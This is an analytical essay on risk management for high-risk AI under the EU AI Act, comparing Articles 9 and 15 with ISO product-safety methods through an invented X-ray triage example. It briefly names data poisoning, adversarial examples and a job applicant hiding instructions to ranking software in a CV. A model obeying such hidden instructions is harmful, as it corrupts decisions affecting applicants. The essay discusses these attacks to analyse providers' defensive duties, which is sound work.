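# Risk management for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: misuse, manipulated inputs, poisoning and drift

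## What does the AI Act require of the provider of a high-risk AI system?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and places few or no requirements on most other systems. The strict requirements fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, a documented and repeated process of finding, estimating and reducing the risks that the AI system poses to people. Article 15 requires the provider to make the AI system accurate, robust and secure.

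The method behind Article 9 comes from product safety, a field that developed around machines and medical devices, which mostly fail by accident. AI systems also fail by accident, but people can misuse them, feed them inputs designed to fool them, or tamper with the data they learn from, and their performance can decline after release even if nobody changes them. How far a provider must manage these further sources of harm depends on the wording of the two articles and how they relate to each other.

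### Who is covered, and from when

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes by which a system becomes high-risk. Under the first, which is based on product safety law, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act (such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys), and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts.

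An amendment of July 2026 narrowed the first route. Under *Article 6*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system that serves only convenience, efficiency or other aims unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component (paragraph 1a), unless its failure would endanger health and safety (paragraph 1b). The second route has always had an exception for systems with an Annex III use that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A provider relying on this exception must document that judgement and register the system. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

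Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Providers therefore have some influence over how their systems are classified. This influence is limited because the definition of intended purpose in *Article 3* covers promotional material and sales statements as well as the instructions and technical documentation, so a use that appears only in an advertisement still counts.

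The Act defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional capacity. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own use is both. Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

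These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The legislators attributed the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15, but they moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements to the machinery law.

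Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, if one unit was sold in time, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption matters for drift, which is change over time in the data a system receives or in what the right answers are. If an exempt model gets worse because the world has changed, its design has not changed, so its provider may have no duty under Article 9 to do anything about it. Neither the article nor the recital settles whether routine retraining counts as a significant change of design.

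### Article 9: the risk management system

*Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) analyses Article 9 closely, based on the Commission's 2021 proposal. Schuett expected no significant changes, and the article kept its structure. But the legislators inserted a new paragraph 3, so Schuett's paragraphs 3 to 9 are paragraphs 4 to 10 of *Article 9* in the European Commission's consolidated text. Some of the new wording also bears on Schuett's conclusions.

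On this reading, Article 9 is a backup to the other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, such as the ones on data quality, logging and human oversight, each remove some risk. Article 9 requires the provider to look for any remaining risk and reduce it to an acceptable level.

Paragraph 1 sets out the basic duty to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. Its passive wording does not identify who must act, but Schuett points out that Article 16 assigns the duty to the provider. The Act does not define the four verbs. Schuett suggests that a provider has established a system once the responsible managers have approved its policies and procedures, and has implemented it once the staff understand and follow them. Documenting the system means having a written version that the provider can show to an authority, and maintaining it means reviewing it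 regularly.

The process itself is in Article 9(2). It must run, and repeat, over the system's entire life, and it has four steps:

- (a) The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise in use for the intended purpose.
- (b) The provider estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, may bring about.
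- (c) The provider evaluates other risks that come to light through post-market monitoring, the collection of experience with the system after release.
- (d) The provider adopts targeted measures against the risks identified under (a).

Article 3(2) of the final Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The 2021 proposal had no definition, so Schuett borrowed a nearly identical one from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards.

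Schuett also interprets how much effort a provider must put into finding risks. Schuett considers a risk "known" if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for instance from a public database of AI incidents. For "foreseeable" risks, Schuett suggests as a rule of thumb that the greater the potential harm, the more effort the provider must make to foresee it. The legislators have since changed "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable", which is compatible with this rule but gives a provider more room to argue that it had searched enough. Even so, a provider would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable once researchers had published it.

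As Schuett reconstructs the process, the provider estimates a risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is, the provider records the decision. If not, the provider takes measures to reduce the risk and estimates it again. If no measure reduces the risk enough, development and deployment must stop. Article 9 does not state this rule explicitly. Schuett treats it as a logical consequence of the process, which seems right, since paragraph 5 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Schuett also thinks the minimum is two rounds, one during development and one before deployment.

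The Act is better read as requiring the provider to address the risks of misuse as well as estimate them. Step (d) refers back only to step (a), which covers only intended use. Read literally, it would let the provider estimate the risks of misuse under step (b) and then leave them as they were. But Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which covers all the steps. The wider reading also gives step (b) a purpose and fits the requirement in paragraph 5 that the overall residual risk be acceptable.

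#### The limit in paragraph 3

The final Act includes a paragraph, missing from the draft that Schuett analysed, that limits the whole article to risks the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, wanted to replace step (b), the step on misuse, with this limit. Schuett observed that the change would narrow the range of risks for which providers are responsible. The legislators kept step (b) and added the limit.

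Paragraph 3 excludes some risks. A plausible example is the effect on a labour market when thousands of employers automate recruitment at once, which no single provider can design away. Attacks and drift mostly remain covered, because the test is whether the provider can reduce the risk, whatever its cause. A provider cannot stop people from wanting to fool a model, or the world from changing, but it can design the system to limit the damage. The exclusion also does not excuse a provider from looking for risks, because it has to analyse a risk to tell whether a design change would reduce it.

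#### Acceptable residual risk and the order of measures

Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how its measures interact with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems and to strike an appropriate balance among them. These requirements can conflict. Schuett mentions, for example, that greater fairness can reduce privacy.

Paragraph 5 requires the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the measures, to be acceptable both for each hazard (each potential source of harm) and for the system as a whole. A provider therefore cannot pass a system by showing only that each hazard is small on its own. The article does not specify to whom the risk must be acceptable or by what criterion. Schuett argues that a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it, and that the Act's protective purpose limits what a provider may accept, whatever the company's own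 appetite for risk. Beyond that, Schuett found providers "left to their own devices", and the final wording gives them no further guidance.

Paragraph 5 of the final text omits two clauses from the 2021 proposal. One tied the acceptability of residual risk to intended use and foreseeable misuse, and the other required the provider to communicate the accepted risks to the user. Paragraph 5 still requires the provider to give deployers the information listed in Article 13.

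The provider must take measures in a fixed order. First, it must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Second, it must, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks it cannot eliminate. Third, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Schuett illustrates the order with a language model that produces toxic text. The provider first retrains the model on better examples, then adds a filter, and then informs users of the remaining risk. Under this order, the provider cannot rely on a warning in the manual when it could feasibly change the design. The provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, so a system for specialists may need different measures from one for general office use, even against the same hazard.

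#### Testing, and people at particular risk

Article 9(6) requires testing to find the most suitable risk management measures and to make sure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Paragraph 7 allows tests in real-world conditions under the safeguards of Article 60. Paragraph 8 requires the provider to always test before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand.

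The proposal referred to "preliminarily defined" metrics, which Schuett took to reflect the immaturity of the field, in which a provider might find that an earlier metric was no longer suitable. The final text uses "prior defined" instead. This wording favours a stricter reading, under which the provider must decide what counts as passing before it runs the test.

The Act contains no figures for these thresholds. Suppose a provider of recruitment software decides to show, with 95% confidence, that the system wrongly rejects fewer than 3% of qualified applicants. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no wrongful rejections among *n* independent test cases would be 0.97 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 99. The provider would therefore meet the threshold by testing the system on 99 qualified applicants and finding no wrongful rejections. The calculation assumes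 that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use. That assumption becomes gradually less accurate with drift and fails immediately when an attacker chooses the input.

Schuett also noticed that providers must manage risk throughout the system's life but are expressly required to test it only until release. This gap remains in the final text.

Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system, in view of its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on persons under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. The 2021 proposal covered only children, but it applied whenever they were likely to access the system or be affected by it, adversely or not. Paragraph 10 lets a provider that already runs a risk management process under another EU law combine it with the one the AI Act requires. The proposal had a similar rule only for banks.

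Schuett suggested three improvements. The final Article 9 omits two of them: rules on how a company should organise its risk management, and a duty to check whether the system works, for instance by internal audit. The third was to make clear that the article concerns risks to individuals, groups and society, not merely risks to the provider's own business. The legislators partly did this by naming health, safety and fundamental rights in step (a).

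### Article 15: errors and attacks

*Article 15*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article uses the word "drift", but the duty of consistent performance over time plainly covers it.

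Machine learning researchers commonly divide the causes of faulty model outputs into two kinds, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as adversarial and non-adversarial factors. Either kind can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 make much the same distinction.

Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Possible measures include backup systems and fail-safe plans. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must also eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a recruitment model that keeps learning from the employer's latest hires learns partly from people it recommended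 itself, so an early bias can reinforce itself.

In Article 15(5) there is an opponent. The system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

- data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data
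- model poisoning, in which someone manipulates a pre-trained component that goes into the system
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, a term that the Act leaves undefined and that usually means attempts to extract training data or the model itself
- model flaws, also undefined, presumably weaknesses in the model that an attacker could exploit.

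The two paragraphs set different standards. The provider must do what is possible against accidents, while its technical solutions against attacks must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The second standard is more flexible and perhaps more realistic, since no known technique protects a model against every hostile input. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also difficult to interpret. A job applicant who hides instructions to the software in a CV is entitled to submit the CV but not to manipulate the ranking, and most readers would probably count that person as unauthorised. The phrase less clearly covers an employee of the deployer who uses legitimate access to manipulate the system.

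### Where the attacker enters Article 9

None of Article 9's ten paragraphs mentions attacks, malicious intent or cybersecurity. However, aai-institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide to engineering practice under the Act, interprets the article as requiring a risk assessment for use outside the intended purpose, "for example by a malicious actor".

Reasonably foreseeable misuse can include malicious acts, because its definition depends on predictable human behaviour, and malice is often predictable. An employee who games ranking software is misusing it in this sense, so step (b) of Article 9(2) can cover a person whom Article 15(5) may not. But Article 3(13) defines misuse as a way of using the system. Someone who plants false records in a public data set may never use the system of a provider that later trains a model on those records, or even know that the system exists. It is hard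 to read "misuse" as covering such a person. Step (a), which focuses on the intended purpose, covers the resulting harm only if the provider already has reason to think of poisoning as a cause.

Article 15(5) supplies that reason. It requires measures against attack to be appropriate to the risks, so somebody has to assess those risks, and Article 9 requires that assessment. The testing duty in Article 9(6) is a second link, because it covers all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 15. Recital 37 of the European Union's 2026 amendment also supports the connection. It lists vulnerability to attacks by third parties, along with bias and poor accuracy, among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, and it describes how companies may include the assessment of all such risks in their existing risk management. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them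 to interpret the articles.

So a provider that followed a quick reading of Article 9 and analysed only intended use and misuse would miss the poisoned data set. To include it, the provider has to estimate a probability and a severity, because the Act defines risk as the combination of the two. It can estimate severity much as it would for an accident, but neither article offers a method for estimating the probability that somebody will decide to attack.

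## How does product-safety risk management work, and which of its assumptions does a trained model break?

Long before the AI Act, engineers had a method for estimating how likely a product is to hurt somebody, and how badly. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC set it out in three documents. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, supplies the common vocabulary and procedure, which ISO 12100 applies to machinery and ISO 14971 to medical devices. ISO last revised ISO 14971 in 2019 and confirmed that edition in March 2025, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Medical devices* (2019). ISO 12100 dates from 2010 and is under revision. The second draft of its new edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the method and adds passages on AI and cybersecurity. BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a further draft from July 2026.

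### From hazard to harm

Product-safety risk management distinguishes between hazards, hazardous situations and harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as electricity or a sharp edge. A hazardous situation occurs when somebody or something is exposed to the hazard, and only then can harm follow.

ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the official guidance on ISO 14971, gives the example of an insulated wire inside an electrical device. The insulation ages and cracks, exposing the wire. A user switches the device on, which puts 220 volts on the wire, and then opens the protective cover. The hazardous situation exists only once the cover is open, and even then the user may notice the wire and come to no harm.

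Analysts often split the probability of harm, P, the same way. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm, so P = P1 × P2. If the events that lead to the hazardous situation are independent, P1 is the product of their probabilities. Suppose that, over a device's lifetime, the wire becomes exposed in one device in 1,000, and a user opens the cover with the power on in one device in 100. P1 is then 1 in 100,000. If one in ten of these situations causes an injury, P is 1 in a million.

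ISO 14971 does not require this split (van Vroonhoven, 2022, *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*), and some practitioners dislike it. In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), an exchange on a forum for regulatory specialists, O'Leary calls the concept "pedagogical and not practical". That criticism may hold for a device with dozens of possible event sequences and no data on most of them, but it applies less to a model that sorts images, because testers can count the model's errors and doctors can estimate what happens to the affected patients.

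Guide 51 breaks the probability down differently, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The ISO machinery draft lists factors that affect whether people can avoid or limit the harm, such as how fast it develops, whether they are aware of the danger, and how skilled and agile they are.

Analysts also disagree about which link in a chain of causes is the hazard. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, gives the example of a software bug that causes the wrong medication to be displayed, which then harms a patient. The bug, the display and the medication all fit the definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. One solution is to use the word only for the last link before the hazardous situation, which here is the medication. Using the word consistently matters more than which definition is chosen,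 because nobody can compare hazard lists from teams that use it differently.

### An invented example: sorting chest X-rays

A hypothetical tool sorts chest X-rays for a group of hospitals. Radiologists normally read the images in order of arrival, but the tool moves any image with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the queue, because a collapsed lung can be fatal if doctors treat it late. All figures about the tool are also invented.

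The tool processes 100,000 images a year, of which 2%, or 2,000, show a collapsed lung. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 95%, so it flags 1,900 of them and misses 100. If 5% of the misses end in serious harm because the image is read too late, there are 5 serious harms a year.

In the method's terms, the hazard is a wrong ranking, the hazardous situation is that a patient has a collapsed lung and the image is waiting in the ordinary queue, and the harm is injury or death from late treatment. Per image, P1 is 100 in 100,000, or 0.001, and P2 is 0.05, so P is one in 20,000. Per patient with a collapsed lung, P1 is 0.05 and P2 is the same, so P is one in 400. Both calculations give 5 harms a year, but the per-image figure sounds much more reassuring, so a provider should state which unit it uses. Patients can do almost nothing to avoid the harm because they do not know how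 the tool ranked their images.

These 5 harms don't include any caused by false alarms, which delay other images, including some with other urgent findings. Van Vroonhoven advises assessing each hazardous situation as a separate risk. A complete analysis of the tool would therefore have another entry for patients delayed by false alarms.

### Judging and reducing the risk

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer begins with a plan that includes the criteria for acceptable risk. According to the ISO guidance, the criteria come first because the results of the assessment could otherwise influence them. Many companies chart levels of severity against levels of probability and mark each combination as negligible, unacceptable or needing further work. Van Vroonhoven warns that such a chart is not in itself a set of criteria, because the criteria also have to reflect the law, the relevant standards and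 the state of the art. Where nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, the guidance allows criteria that depend on severity alone.

If the risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer has to reduce it. Guide 51 sets an order of priority:

1. inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or reduces the risk by changing the product itself
2. guards and protective devices
3. information for users.

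ISO/IEC justify this order by experience. A measure built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. Van Vroonhoven's examples for medical devices include a single-use device that physically cannot be reused, a cover against electric shock, and a warning about high voltage.

For the X-ray tool, a safe design might let the model reorder the queue but never remove an image from it, so a radiologist still reads every one. The provider could also lower the score at which the tool flags an image, which would catch more collapsed lungs but also cause more false alarms. A protective measure would be an alarm for any image that has waited longer than an hour, whatever its ranking. The provider could also tell radiologists in the instructions that the tool misses about one collapsed lung in 20.

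After taking the measures, the manufacturer verifies that they are in place and work, checks that they have not created new risks, and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is too high and reducing it further is not practicable, ISO 14971 permits the manufacturer to weigh it against the benefits. Without the X-ray tool, all 2,000 patients would wait in the ordinary queue. If 5% of them came to serious harm, there would be 100 harms a year, compared with 5 with the tool. The tool would pass this comparison, but the provider must still take the practicable measures first.

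The manufacturer then judges all the residual risks together, as Article 9 also requires, and reviews whether it has carried out the plan. Like the Act, the older method includes post-market monitoring. After release, the manufacturer must actively collect information, decide whether it bears on safety, and act on it, for instance by reassessing a risk or adding a measure.

According to the machinery draft, designers should spend their resources on reducing risk rather than on "absolute precision in risk estimation", and should not take a lack of recorded accidents as a sign of low risk. The second warning applies especially to providers of new AI systems, because those systems have no accident record.

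### Failure mode and effects analysis

The standards largely let manufacturers choose their technique for finding risks. One of the most common is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which manufacturers start with the parts of a product and work out how each could fail. Van Vroonhoven lists FMEA among the structured techniques that came into use for product development after the Second World War, largely because of aviation, space flight and nuclear power. Fault tree analysis dates from the same period and traces an unwanted event back to its causes.

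In an FMEA, a team lists the components or process steps and the ways each can go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the team records the effect, the cause and any existing controls. In the traditional version, the team scores severity, frequency of occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. It deals with the highest numbers first, then scores those rows again. An extract for the X-ray tool might look like this, again with invented scores. In all three rows, an urgent image stays in the ordinary queue, so the severity is the same.

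| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network link | Image never reaches the tool | Server outage | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 |
| Results database | Result goes to the wrong image | Programming error | 7 | 2 | 6 | 84 |
| Model | Collapsed lung gets a low score | Unclear | 7 | 5 | 9 | 315 |

FMEA works best for the first two rows, because each lists a cause that an engineer can remove, with a second server or a corrected line of code. It helps least with the third row, which has by far the highest number. The team cannot usefully divide the model into smaller parts and ask how each fails, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers acting together. That single row therefore covers 100 missed patients a year, whose images the model may have misjudged for quite different reasons.

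FMEA also has weaknesses unrelated to AI. Its scores are rankings, so multiplying them can mislead. A severity of 10 with other scores of 2 and 3 gives 60, as does a severity of 3 with other scores of 5 and 4. The technique usually considers one failure at a time, and it finds only harms that begin with a failure. In their forum exchange, Bills says FMEA is of limited use in risk management, as are all the tools. FMEA is still worth doing for the X-ray system because servers and databases do fail, but it is not enough on its own.

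### What the draft European standard adopts and adds

A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), is meant to turn Article 9 into a procedure that companies can follow. It went out for comment in May 2026. Its introduction places it in the tradition of "product-safety-focused risk management", and its clauses closely follow the order of ISO 14971: plan, risk analysis, evaluation, control, overall residual risk, review and activities after release.

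ISO (2019) requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The draft also repeats that sentence almost word for word, replacing "manufacturers" with "providers". A provider of the X-ray tool could therefore follow the draft in every detail without learning whether 5 serious harms a year are too many. Schuett's complaint that Article 9 leaves providers to decide this themselves still applies. But the draft's contents list has separate entries for the company's policy on acceptability, the criteria for individual risks and the criteria for the overall risk, so a provider would at least have to show how it reached its answer.

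The biggest addition is to the meaning of harm. *AI Risk Management*, iTeh Standards' online preview of the same draft, defines harm to include any interference with fundamental rights as well as injury to health. Reading a person's private data without consent is therefore a harm even if nothing else follows. Damage to property, which ISO 14971 counts as harm in its own right, counts here only if it can lead to injury or to an interference with rights.

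This definition does not fit P1 and P2 well. If a recruitment tool ranks applicants lower because of their ethnic origin, the discrimination is itself the harm, so P2 is 1 and the probability of harm equals P1. The severity of such harm is also harder to grade than that of a burn or a fracture, although the draft does not require a numerical measure. The draft also distinguishes qualified rights, which the law may limit under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may ever infringe. It is hard to see how a provider could call any probability of infringing an absolute right acceptable. The draft has an annex on acceptability criteria for interferences with rights, which suggests that this difficulty was recognised during drafting.

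Other additions concern the process:

- **Risk scenarios.** The draft asks providers to identify these along with hazards and hazardous situations. An annex places the risk scenario between the hazard and the hazardous situation, where ISO 14971 has the sequence of events.
- **Misuse.** Reasonably foreseeable misuse has a subclause of its own, whereas ISO 14971 deals with it alongside intended use. A note says that misuse can be intentional, as ISO 14971 already did.
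- **Testing.** A full clause covers test plans, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. ISO 14971 has no such clause and leaves testing mostly to the verification of risk control measures. The new clause matches the testing duties in Article 9.
- **Activities before and after release.** This clause adds the period before release, but otherwise keeps ISO 14971's headings: collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it.

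The draft also has a clause on the hierarchy of risk control. Article 9(5) already puts design first, since it reserves control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, though it contains no phrase like "order of priority". *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE that predates the May draft, instead presents the hierarchy as the standard's addition, because Article 9 "does not describe any prioritization" of measures. That reading is more defensible for the last step, since nothing in the paragraph says that information for deployers is a last resort. The standard adds an explicit ranking and guidance on how to apply it.

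### Failures without a fault

The method was developed for products in which something breaks or somebody makes a mistake, and the ISO guidance accordingly divides faults into random and systematic ones. Random faults, such as corrosion or a failed circuit, often have a known probability. A systematic fault comes from an error in some activity, such as specifying the wrong fuse, and stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs or conditions triggers it. Its frequency is hard to measure, and experts have not agreed on how to estimate it, so the guidance tells manufacturers to concentrate on preventing systematic faults.

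A model can miss a collapsed lung without anyone having made an error. If its sensitivity is 95%, it misses one case in 20 even when it works exactly as its developers expected. These misses resemble systematic faults because the same image will normally produce the same miss each time, much as the hepatitis test in the guidance has an antibody that does not detect some variants of the virus. The guidance recognises that products such as defibrillators and scalpels can be dangerous without any fault. However, the property that makes those products dangerous also makes them useful, and surgeons already know that scalpels are sharp.

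The guidance's advice on systematic faults therefore fits model errors poorly. A provider can measure how often the model misses a collapsed lung by running it on images with known answers, but more careful work won't prevent every miss, because any model of this kind will make some errors.

The car industry met this problem earlier. Its main standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctions, but a camera can miss a pedestrian against a low sun without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the function itself is not good enough for the situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, as well as broken parts. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to make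 the known hazardous scenarios safer, and search and test for unknown ones until they have grounds to believe that few remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, extends this approach to AI in vehicles. It treats errors in a model's output as a source of risk in their own right, and manages them through the choice of data, training, testing and monitoring in use. For the X-ray tool, this would mean looking for the kinds of image on which the model does badly, perhaps small collapses or images from portable scanners, and measuring its sensitivity on each. An average sensitivity of 95% could hide a group of patients for whom it is 70%. ISO 21448 removes the assumption about faults, but it leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards and so keeps the assumption that nobody is attacking. Medical devices will soon have comparable guidance. According to IEC's *Medical devices*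 (2026), a specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning was approved for publication in June 2026.

### Causes that are not independent

Multiplying probabilities to obtain P1 is correct only if the events are independent. Independence is a fair approximation for the exposed wire, because cracks in the insulation do not make a user more likely to open the cover. The errors of trained models, however, are often correlated.

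Suppose the provider of the X-ray tool adds a second model, also with a sensitivity of 95%, and the tool flags an image if either model does. If the models' errors were independent, both would miss 0.25% of the 2,000 cases, which is 5 patients a year instead of 100, and there would be one serious harm every four years. But if both models learned from the same archive of images, they probably miss many of the same images. If the second model misses 80 of the 100 patients whom the first one misses, the tool still misses those 80, and 4 serious harms a year remain, 16 times as many as if the errors were independent. The provider can find out how many misses the models share by testing them together on the same images, but not by testing each separately.

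An attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly by making unlikely events coincide. They can look for an alteration that fools both models, and the models' error rates on ordinary images give little indication of how hard it would be to find one.

### A product that does not stay as sold

Machines also change as they wear out, and the ISO machinery draft requires designers to consider the lifetime of parts and the intervals between services. Inspecting a machine can reveal wear. But a model can get worse without changing at all, if the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients, and inspecting the model would not reveal the decline. In the invented example, each percentage point of sensitivity that the tool loses means 20 more missed patients and one more serious harm a year.

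The machinery draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI as a possible cause of malfunction. That phrase fits a system that keeps learning in use, but not a fixed model in a hospital where conditions change, and the fixed model is probably the more common case for many high-risk systems.

### Behaviour that nobody can fully specify

The European draft defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a product fulfils specified requirements. The designer of a machine guard can state exactly that a finger must not fit through the opening. Nobody can define in pixels what a collapsed lung looks like in every patient, which is why developers train a model instead. The training images take the place of a specification, and they may specify the wrong thing. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. If many of the training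 images contain a drain, the model may learn to recognise drains and overlook untreated patients, who need the tool most.

The provider can still set a statistical requirement, such as a sensitivity of at least 95% on a given set of test images. Because this requirement applies to an average, meeting it does not guarantee a correct result for the next patient.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first in its hierarchy of measures because built-in measures tend to stay effective. Retraining a model changes the design, but the improvement may not last when the data change, and the new model may misjudge some images that the old one judged correctly. Retraining therefore should not count as inherently safe design merely because it happens during development. By the logic of Guide 51, the most dependable design measures are in the system around the model. For example, if the tool can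 only reorder the queue, it cannot hide an image from the radiologist, however badly the model performs.

### Somebody who wants the product to fail

Malice has little place in traditional risk management. Van Vroonhoven notes that sabotage usually falls outside the misuse a manufacturer has to foresee, but makes an exception for hacking, which can be foreseeable. Similarly, the machinery draft excludes illegal misuse from the risk assessment but requires designers to consider cyber threats that could affect safety.

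The standards differ on where an attack belongs in the chain from hazard to harm. According to the machinery draft, a cybersecurity breach creates no new hazards and only triggers hazardous events. This makes sense for a robot arm, because an intruder can misuse only the force the arm already has. According to a note to the definition of hazard in the European draft on AI, cyber threats can both cause hazards and be hazards themselves. This wider view suits a law that protects fundamental rights, because a person who extracts private records from a model does harm without any physical hazard such as a moving part or high voltage.

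Both approaches bring the attacker into the analysis, but they still need an estimate of P1. The X-ray tool's P1 comes from a test on images that nobody had tampered with. If someone alters images so that the model misses a collapsed lung, the 95% no longer applies to those images, and the estimate of 5 harms a year does not include harm to those patients.

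## Which misuse must a provider foresee?

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition applies whether or not the user is to blame. For example, the Act treats it as reasonably foreseeable misuse when a radiologist stops checking the images that an X-ray tool has not flagged. The radiologist means no harm, but patients can suffer as much as if an intruder had altered the images.

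The idea predates the Act. ISO/IEC Guide 51 has almost the same definition, but it refers to "readily predictable" human behaviour and omits interaction with other systems. For machinery, ISO 12100 lists typical causes, including lapses of concentration, taking the line of least resistance and pressure to keep a machine running. "Readily predictable" suggests conduct that any experienced designer would expect, whereas "reasonably foreseeable" could include conduct that takes some research to identify. The difference is probably small, because Recital 65, as published by the European Commission, uses the older phrase to explain the Act's term. The recital also ties the prediction to the characteristics and use of the particular system. A provider therefore has to predict how a radiologist with 200 images to read in a morning will use this tool, rather than how people in general use software.

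The draft European standard on AI risk management, as previewed by iTeh Standards, repeats the Act's definition and adds in two notes that foreseeable behaviour includes that of all types of relevant users, and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. For the X-ray tool, the relevant users presumably include the junior doctor on night duty and the technician who configures the queue, as well as the radiologist named in the manual.

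Step (b) of Article 9(2) does not cover misuse that nobody could have foreseen, but Schuett points out that step (c) covers it once it appears in the provider's monitoring data.

### Must the provider reduce the risks of misuse, or only estimate them?

Step (d) of Article 9(2), on risk management measures, refers back to step (a), on intended use, but not to step (b), on misuse. This wording can be read in three ways.

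On a narrow reading, the provider only has to work out how likely and how serious the misuse is and write it down. The wording of step (d) supports this reading. The removal of the 2021 proposal's clause on misuse from what is now Article 9(5) is poor evidence that the legislators wanted to do less about misuse, because that clause limited the provider's duty. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reprints the clause, which began with "provided that" and excused the provider from answering for misuse that was not reasonably foreseeable.

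Under a middle reading, the provider identifies a hazard in step (a), such as a wrong ranking, and estimates in step (b) how much harm it will cause in intended use and misuse together. The measures must then address all of the estimated harm. This reading fits the wording of step (d) and covers the radiologist who trusts the tool too much, because the hazard is still a wrong ranking. It leaves out harm that only misuse can produce. For example, if an insurer obtained the tool's scores and used them to set premiums, the provider would not have found that hazard by analysing intended use.

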